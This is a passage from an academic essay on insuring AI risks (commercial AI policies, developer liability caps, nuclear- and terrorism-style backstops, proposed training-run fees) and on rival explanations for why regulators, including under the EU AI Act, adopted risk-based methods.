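A few firms sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Cristian Trout, who works for one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), thinks the exclusions create an opening for such start-ups. AIUC insures a customer for up to $50 million, and its rival Armilla for up to $25 million. These limits are small compared with the lawsuits large companies face, but they could cover many routine mistakes.

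Munich Re has offered a policy on the performance of AI systems since 2018. Insurer and customer agree on an error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. For example, a bank might use a program that is supposed to misread no more than 2 in 100 mortgage applications. If it misreads 5 in 100, the policy pays for the extra errors, and nobody has to decide whether an engineer was at fault. This comes very close to Ewald's idea of a risk, with a measurable rate, a population of applications and a sum of money set in advance.

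The policies are easiest to sell to companies that control their own AI. AXA XL's 2024 extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, because an underwriter can inspect their data and testing. It does not cover companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do.

Ordinary AI losses fit Ewald's account fairly well, even if the market is young. They fit Beck's less well, because he treated insurers' refusal as a sign that a hazard could no longer be calculated. Insurers are refusing to cover wrong invoices and misleading chatbots, which are neither catastrophic nor impossible to count. They refuse partly because they have not yet collected the data, and partly because they fear correlated claims. Government policy also affects what they will sell. In March 2026 four Chinese ministries and agencies issued guidelines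 to expand insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, with a national system of reserves to support it.

### What developers can buy for themselves

The companies that build the largest models have trouble insuring themselves even against lawsuits. OpenAI had reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that sum, at $1.5 billion. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for it. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, insurers that a company owns and funds itself. A captive can set money aside for a bad year, but it spreads the loss beyond the company only if it buys reinsurance.

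Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on the service and loses $5 million because of the service's errors can recover at most $100,000. Developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims. Most other losses stay with the business that used the model or the person who was harmed.

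When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026) that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity for a catastrophe (quoted in Nolan). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the warning also covered insurers' expertise.

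Companies have a legal reason to list every danger in such a document, since shareholders may sue over an omission. Anthropic did not say how likely a catastrophe was or how much it might cost. Its warning also comes from a customer, not an insurer, so it isn't quite the evidence Beck looked for. Still, comparing a $10 trillion loss with reinsurers' capital suggests Anthropic was right about insurance capacity.

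### How America insures reactors and terrorism

Governments have helped insure against enormous losses before. In the 1950s American insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident, and electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added a federal guarantee of $500 million. For large commercial reactors, Congress later replaced that guarantee with payments from the industry.

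The terrorism insurance scheme Congress created in 2002 gives private insurers free reinsurance. It pays only after Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, and only if insured losses exceed $200 million in a year.

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must take part | Reactor operators must buy cover | Insurers must offer cover, but most businesses may decline it |
| Who pays first | Private insurers, up to $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of policy |
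| Who pays next | All operators, up to about $166 million per reactor | The government pays 80% of the remainder and the insurer 20% |
| Overall limit | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion per year |

If a reactor accident caused $5 billion of harm to the public, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. The operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors would share the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. The law limits each reactor's contribution to around $25 million a year, so they would pay over about two years. The operators therefore don't need to keep the full $16 billion in a fund.

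An insurer that collected $1 billion in relevant premiums last year and now faces $700 million in terrorism claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million. It can recover this money later through a surcharge on business policies, and after smaller attacks it must recover 140 per cent of what it paid.

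Neither scheme has faced the kind of loss that justified it. The largest nuclear payout, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, was about $71 million. Treasury certified no act of terrorism in the programme's first twenty years. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion, though this includes cleaning up the plant, which the American liability scheme does not cover. Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims if an accident exceeds the $16 billion limit.

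Private insurers refused to cover the largest losses, as Beck said they would, but through these schemes governments and industries found a way to pay for a good part of them. Price-Anderson resembles the French accident law of 1898. After a serious enough release of radiation, operators give up most defences based on fault, and in return the law limits what they owe. French employers, however, could estimate next year's injuries from last year's, while lawmakers had no comparable record when they set the nuclear limit.

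### Compulsory and pooled cover for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for AI. Only developers of the most advanced models would be liable for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses, and they would be liable whether or not they had been careless. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory liability insurance based on the nuclear scheme.

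Such a law would address the fact that a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million. It would have little financial reason to spend $1.5 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger. If it had to carry $200 billion of insurance, the pure premium would be $2 billion without the safeguard. A large enough discount for installing the safeguard would make it worth buying.

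Trout thinks compulsory insurance would also counter the "winner's curse", in which the companies leading the race to build AI may be those that most underestimate the danger. They would have to pay a known premium now instead of facing a vague cost later.

The sums are a problem, however. Trout gives $200 billion as an example of a high limit, and suggests that raising it much further would not make developers more careful. That limit is over a quarter of Aon's figure for all reinsurance capital, and 4,000 times the most that AIUC will insure for one customer. Requiring such cover now would in effect stop development, unless the legislature also arranged for somebody to provide it.

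Allen favours building up cover in layers. He cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, insurers, AI developers and RAND, which sketches about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with federal money used only for losses above that. If five developers had to fund a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion, far more than a nuclear operator owes for one reactor, and would have a strong reason to care about the others' safety. But a disaster that emptied the pool might also lead governments to shut down similar models, which would ruin the companies that were supposed to refill it.

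Allen recognizes that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. Reactors are few, their locations are known and a single agency inspects them, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Somebody would have to decide which losses came from one "event". After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion because the policies excluded acts of war, before settling in January 2024. A public scheme for AI could produce similar disputes unless the law defines the event beforehand.

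He also says that a federal backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. But even without paying any claims, it might lead developers to take more chances if they expected taxpayers to cover the worst outcome. The July report warned that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and has encouraged moral hazard. Governments already have this problem to some extent, since they can't credibly promise to ignore the victims of a disaster.

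### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. In 1959, American car insurers founded an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results, which have influenced how manufacturers design vehicles. Such influence is government in Foucault's wide sense, and Trout calls insurers "quasi-regulators".

His main example is again nuclear power. Nuclear accidents are too rare for statistics, so insurers model how one might happen and send engineers to inspect the plants. Members of the industry's mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, must also join an institute that inspects reactors and shares good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. Trout argued in 2024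 that insurers of catastrophic AI risk would do the same kind of work.

Cyber insurance has a less encouraging record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen discusses, concluded that it largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price, and an insurer that insists on expensive precautions can lose customers to one that doesn't. Insurers also asked shallow questions and did not consistently hold customers to their answers. They reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks.

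*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Its baseline is the care that companies would take without insurance. Cover tends to reduce that care, while the insurer's inspections and conditions tend to increase it. Suppose an uninsured company has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster, and insurance alone would raise this to 1.3 per cent. If inspections then lower the chance to 0.8 per cent, the public is safer than it would be without insurance, but if they lower it only to 1.1 per cent, the public is less safe.

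On this account, insurers add least where customers already punish bad products, as when a chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers loses business. Insurers can do more about catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because the market gives developers less reason to prevent them and people are bad at thinking about rare disasters. But Trout does not expect a suitable insurance market to form by itself. He recommends a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks rather than a broad, permissive one, with a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few major developers. Under his proposal, developers could not meet the requirement with a captive alone.

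This is more cautious than his 2024 paper, in which he argued that the usual obstacles to regulation by insurers would be absent for catastrophic AI risks. The theory explains the cyber and nuclear cases well, but they are a weak test of it because he built it partly from such cases. Insuring AI developers would test it on a new case. A single insurer would also have little competition to keep its prices down or its inspectors alert. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

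AIUC makes its cover depend on a certificate of AI safety and reliability, with outside tests every quarter. Unlike Power's auditors, the insurer loses money if the certificate turns out to be worthless. Allen wants governments to license independent bodies to issue similar certificates, and Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such bodies in a trial from July 2027. Allen discloses that the nonprofit Fathom, which developed this idea, paid for his report. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest he is right to worry. A licence can help if the licensing authority repeats some of the tests.

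### Losses that leave nobody to pay

Compulsory cover and public guarantees work only if somebody can still pay, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay or to claim. Trout points out that even governments are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning nobody could make them pay afterwards.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) therefore suggests charging developers for the danger in advance. They would pay the government a fee each time they trained a sufficiently large model. To set the fee, officials would survey experts, including those at the companies, on the chance of various disasters. The money would help fund safety research. Nuclear operators once paid a similar fee for their federal guarantee, but it depended on the reactor's power output, so they could not lower it by running the plant more carefully.

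An official cannot easily tell whether an expert's estimate is honest. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which experts give their own answers and also predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If they expect 15 per cent of the group to see a serious danger but 30 per cent report one, those who report it earn a bonus. Under certain assumptions, an expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do.

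Even honest experts can be wrong, and there would never be any claims data to correct their forecasts. A fee based on the AI experts' median forecast of extinction in the 2022 tournament would be about eight times as high as one based on the superforecasters' median. Either fee might still be better than none, because even a rough fee could make developers reconsider a dangerous training run, provided that safer runs cost them less.

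Trout himself compares the scheme to a tax on pollution. In the case of extinction, it would charge a premium but pay no compensation, so it would govern developers without being insurance in Ewald's sense. The premium would be useful only if it helped prevent the disaster. Beck's claim that some hazards cannot be compensated is hardest to dispute for such losses.

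## Other explanations of why regulators turned to risk

Scholars of governmentality can describe almost any arrangement in AI governance, from the lists in the EU's AI Act to a fee on large training runs, but they may not be able to explain why anyone adopted it. A good explanation should help predict which officials will organize their work around risk, and show why others with similar problems do not. Political scientists, lawyers and sociologists have offered several rival explanations based on staffing, blame, markets and power.

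### Too many firms and too few inspectors

The simplest explanation is that regulators can't inspect everyone. In a 2010 article, the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin described risk-based regulation as sorting firms by how much their rule-breaking would threaten the regulator's objectives. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the five tasks that Black and Baldwin thought every such regulator has: deciding who or what is at risk, setting the level of risk it will tolerate, assessing the risks, categorizing them, and assigning staff and money by category.

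Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 firms and can inspect 1,000 of them a year. Each of 500 firms has a 20 per cent chance of a serious breach, and each of the other 9,500 has a 1 per cent chance. Inspectors who choose firms at random will find about 20 breaches. If they visit all 500 higher-risk firms and 500 of the others, they will find about 105.

If regulators adopted risk-based regulation because resources were scarce, they should target their inspections more when budgets fall or the number of firms grows, whatever they think about the proper role of the state. The governmentality account gives no reason to expect this. The two explanations are otherwise compatible, since a shortage of inspectors gives a regulator a reason to set priorities, and a Foucauldian can study the scoring system it uses to set them.

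A shortage of staff explains risk-based inspections better than it explains the AI Act's risk tiers. The tiers determine a company's legal duties, not whom an inspector visits first, and lawmakers wrote them before most countries had any AI inspectors. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* reports that many member states are late in setting up enforcement authorities. Lawmakers may have foreseen the shortage, which would help explain why most providers assess their own systems. But a regulator with few staff can also wait for complaints, as New York City largely did with hiring software.

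### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

In the example above, the targeted inspections still miss about 90 breaches. If one of those breaches kills somebody, journalists will ask why no inspector had been there. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell argue in *A theory of risk colonization* (2006) that such questions are a main reason why regulators talk about risk. They distinguish societal risks, which threaten the public, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator or the legitimacy of its methods. Power's distinction between primary and secondary risk is similar, but Rothstein and his colleagues use theirs to explain how talk of risk spreads from one field of government to another.

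The process has two stages. In the first, governments demand more open and consistent regulation, which brings more failures to light. Regulators respond by describing their work as managing risks, because the word "risk" implies that some harm will happen even if everybody does their job. In the second stage, regulators' efforts to protect their institution change which dangers to the public they notice. This exposes the institution to new criticism, and the process repeats.

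In *Colonised by Risk*, Rothstein (2006) thinks that offenders on probation, mental health patients and children in the care of welfare services became "risk management problems" as state agencies had to answer for more of their own failures. Castel emphasized computers and planners when explaining a similar change. If Rothstein is right, we would expect agencies to adopt the language of risk after outsiders start to scrutinize them, even where the technology stays the same.

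British officials have used risk to defend themselves against blame. After 23 Chinese cockle-pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay in 2004, the Health and Safety Executive tightened its guidance and enforcement, but its spokesman also said that "life is full of risk". *From the 'Neurotic' to the 'Rationalising' State* describes a speech the following year in which the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that decision-makers were under enormous pressure to eliminate risks in ways out of all proportion to the likely damage. He promised regulation based on risk. These examples show that risk was useful against blame, but they are weaker evidence that officials adopted it for that purpose.

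This explanation is also compatible with Foucault's wide sense of government. Published targets and inquiries are ways of shaping how officials behave, so they govern the regulators themselves. The theory of risk colonization adds a motive for regulators to turn to risk and a reason to expect agencies to differ.

### Britain, France and Germany

Differences between countries provide the best test of whether a shared way of thinking about government is enough to produce risk-based regulation. If it were, Britain, France and Germany should have adopted such regulation to a similar extent, since all three have expert administrations, plenty of statistics and pressure to save money. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, found that risk-based regulation had spread widely in Britain but much less in France and Germany. They relate this to how each country's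 institutions identify and accept failures.

Rothstein, in *Exploring national cultures of risk governance*, gives the example of the 2009 flu pandemic. The French health minister decided to vaccinate everyone, although vaccinating a third of the population would have been enough to stop the virus spreading easily. She had no legal grounds for choosing which third should come first. French citizens expect the state to provide security, and the constitution guarantees them equality, so it is hard for a minister to say that some people may have to suffer for the collective good.

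German law has a different obstacle. The state must protect people from danger but has no grounds to act where there is none. Courts tolerate very small "residual" risks but have no method for trading larger ones against cost. Germany does set a probability for floods, since the state undertakes to protect people against every flood that happens at least once in 100 years. But it gives a sparsely populated valley the same protection as a city. If a once-in-100-years flood would hit 200 people in the valley and 200,000 in the city, the expected number of victims is 2 a year in the valley and 2,000 in the city. *The limits and variety of risk‐based governance* (Krieger, 2013) compares German and English flood management to challenge the idea that risk-based governance can work the same way everywhere.

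The French result is hard to reconcile with the view that governing through risk is a single way of thinking, because Ewald took France as his model. French social insurance shares losses among citizens, whereas risk-based regulation may give some citizens less protection than others, so a country can welcome the first and resist the second. The French data authority made a similar distinction in its decision on GAMIN, accepting statistics about infants but not the automatic selection of individual children.

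This comparison does not completely separate institutions from ways of thinking. The German doctrine comes from nineteenth-century liberal ideas about when the state may interfere in people's lives, the kind of thing Foucault studied. Rothstein's examples also come from a short article on initial findings. *How states account for failure in Europe, Interview data* (Rothstein, 2017) reports that the project's British team held 39 formal interviews in Britain and only 17 in France, Germany and the Netherlands together, although it had partner universities in those three countries.

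### Workplaces and food in one country

*Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015) avoids much of this difficulty by comparing two kinds of regulation within Britain. Since 1974, employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", so even a fatal accident doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. But a rule that goes back to 1872 forbids businesses to sell food that is "injurious to health". A business can defend itself by proving that it made all reasonable checks, but the court does not weigh the cost of a further check against its benefit.

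Workplace safety and food regulators shared staff and faced the same political pressure to adopt risk-based methods. The researchers explain the difference between them mainly by history and by who could bargain with whom. Lord Robens, the head of the state coal industry, reviewed workplace safety in 1972 and extended a principle from mining law to all workplaces. Unions and employers had seats on the new safety commission and could agree on acceptable risks on behalf of their members. No comparable group could speak for all food consumers. After the mad cow disease scandal, the government created a new food agency but kept the old legal duty.

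Food inspections became more risk-based from the late 1980s. Local inspectors had too many premises to visit, and many of them checked both workplaces and restaurants, so they began to use their workplace scoring system for food inspections too. In 2005 a review sponsored by the Treasury presented these inspections as a model for reducing burdens on business, and the government then made the approach compulsory for regulators in general. Meat was the main exception, because vets used their influence to preserve the rule that somebody must inspect every carcass.

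This is good evidence that institutions matter more than a shared way of thinking, at least for the goals of regulation. It also counts against the view that risk-based regulation began as a neoliberal project, since Robens's reform came before Margaret Thatcher's government and extended protection to millions of workers. The spread of scoring among local inspectors supports Black and Baldwin's account. But the evidence comes from only two fields and about twenty interviews.

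The blame explanation looks suspiciously flexible here. Demeritt and his colleagues say that the workplace regulator used risk because people would blame it for accidents, and that the food agency had less need to because it could blame local authorities or businesses. They reduce the problem by predicting that regulators that both make and enforce the rules should want risk-based methods most, because these regulators have nobody else to blame.

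The EU's AI rules offer a test of this prediction. The European Commission writes guidance for general-purpose models and also enforces the rules on them, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on hiring tools. If the prediction is right, the Commission should be more eager than national authorities to publish a ranking of what it will check first and what it will tolerate.

### Building a European market for AI

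The political scientist Regine Paul explains the AI Act's use of risk in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024), which analyses documents and interviews with experts. In her view, the Commission used risk to divide an uncertain field into parts and to build a common market for AI with a reputation for being trustworthy. A company would rather meet one set of rules than 27 national ones, and customers may trust AI products more if the worst are illegal. Paul concludes that neither rational problem-solving nor a search for legitimacy fully explains the Commission's choice to regulate by risk.

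If Paul is right, we would expect the law to follow market needs more closely than rates of harm. Much of the Act's history fits this prediction, including the delay of the high-risk duties, which was partly due to the cost to companies. *European Artificial Intelligence Policy as Digital Single Market Making* (Krarup and Horst, 2023) also examines how market-making and ethical AI fit together in EU policy, using all the official EU documents on AI.

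The documents may not show what officials really want, however. Much of the EU's power to pass such laws comes from its task of building a single market, so its lawyers have to justify them in market terms whatever the officials' motives. Paul's explanation also fits both strict rules, which build trust, and lenient ones, which save money. It would be stronger if Paul specified when the Commission prefers one to the other.

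A comparison between countries still supports her. In 2024 the EU adopted the Act, the best-known "risk-based" law on AI. It bound France and Germany, where risk-based regulation had made little progress, while Britain, whose governments had promoted such regulation for two decades, had no comparable statute. A common market explains this better than a shared way of thinking does.

The Act also adopts the language of risk more than the method, so the pattern is weaker evidence against Rothstein's work than it first appears. A use is either on the Act's list or not, which looks rather like the German distinction between danger and no danger.

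Market-building cannot explain every proposal that borrows from the Act. Fry reports that the Australian government proposed a high-risk category that drew on the EU's definition. Australia is outside the European market, so imitation is a more likely reason.

Paul largely agrees with the Foucauldians about how the Act's categories work, but also identifies who wanted them and what they hoped to gain.

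### Tierney on who benefits from risk analysis

Kathleen Tierney, an American sociologist who studies disasters, puts more emphasis on power. In *Toward a Critical Sociology of Risk* (1999), she argued that her colleagues paid too much attention to how ordinary people perceive risks, and too little to the companies and state agencies that create risks and influence how experts estimate them. A risk analysis can serve these elites by making a danger they impose on others look like a technical matter.

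If this view is right, estimates should change depending on who pays for them, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did. AI developers also have an obvious interest in where they set their own safety thresholds. Fry similarly argues that risk-based AI rules reproduce existing inequalities, but acknowledges that there is little evidence yet because governments have not fully put the rules into effect.

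British regulation only partly supports Tierney's argument. Unions as well as employers defended the risk-based law on workplaces. Large food manufacturers could benefit from strict rules, because they absorb the cost more easily than small competitors. (David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic relies on the same mechanism.) Powerful companies therefore don't always want regulators to weigh risks against costs. Tierney's argument better explains who gains from a particular risk estimate than why regulators use risk at all.

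Foucauldians could add a close study of how analysts produce these estimates. They are less inclined to start their explanations with interests. Rose and colleagues describe governmentality studies, like some sociologists of science, as agnostic about "why" and "in whose interest".

### Criticism from inside governmentality studies

Some of the sharpest criticism of the approach came from people who used it. In a 1997 article, Pat O'Malley, Lorna Weir and Clifford Shearing complained that their colleagues studied the plans of those who govern but neglected the messy politics around them. Resistance then appears mainly as an obstacle that makes a programme fail, even though the people being governed may help to shape it. The same year, David Garland made a related complaint about studies of crime. He wanted researchers to study how programmes worked in practice, and pointed out that much punishment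 expresses anger and has little to do with calculated management.

Both criticisms apply to AI. A scholar who reads only the AI Act will learn about its technical files and databases, but not how engineers fill in the files or what they leave out. Lawmakers added the ban on "nudification" apps after a public scandal, and outrage probably explains the ban better than a technique for managing populations does.

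Another criticism is that the concepts can be stretched to fit any case. A company can be described as governed if it tests its models because the law requires it, as governing itself if it tests them voluntarily, and as resisting if it refuses. Rose and colleagues themselves object to "cookie-cutter" studies, which find a neoliberal element in a programme and treat the label as an explanation. They note that George W. Bush's government also had a religious and moral agenda that owed little to neoliberalism.

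O'Malley co-wrote this 2006 review, which answers criticisms he had helped to make. The review insists that the programmes it discusses are plans that real planners made, and that studying them does not mean assuming anyone carried them out. It calls the charge about resistance far-fetched, because histories of governmentality are full of conflicts between rival programmes. It sees "limited truth" in the charge that these studies examine only texts, but replies that governmentality was never meant to be a sociology of implementation. It presents governmentality as one method to use alongside others, mainly for asking how people govern, not why.

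The defence works for much of the literature, since a study of how insurers classify accidents need not explain an election. Foucauldians are also not the only scholars who neglect practice. Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(5)* (2019), a review of the evidence, finds that most scholarly debate concerns theory and policy rather than implementation.

But scholars who use this defence, and say they only ask how people govern, cannot also claim that a way of thinking caused the AI Act, or that the Act's rules changed what companies do. Ewald and Castel, however, both made causal claims. Ewald argued that insurance led to a new kind of solidarity, and Castel argued that planners were gaining power over doctors. Claims like these need the same kind of evidence as claims about budgets or blame.

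### What would count against the governmentality account

One way to test the governmentality account is to predict which national authorities will use risk scores to decide whose AI systems they inspect. If researchers could do this from each authority's staffing, its exposure to blame and its government's economic interests, and information about how officials think did not improve the predictions, the account would add nothing to the explanation of why authorities adopted the scores.

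Researchers could use the Act's timetable to test the claim that its categories shape conduct. They could compare private companies' hiring tools that first go on sale just before the deadline of 2 December 2027 with similar tools that go on sale just after it. The earlier tools would escape the high-risk duties for a time. Two years later, researchers could check how often each provider looks for wrongful rejections and whether it corrects them. They could also send all the tools the same applications from invented candidates. They would need measurements from before the deadline too, because careless companies might have hurried to sell early.

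If the two groups of companies behaved alike except in their paperwork, that would be evidence against the claim that the Act makes providers monitor and correct themselves. A Foucauldian could reply that programmes of government usually fail, as Miller and Rose have long maintained. The Foucauldian account would then still describe what lawmakers planned, but not how AI companies are governed.
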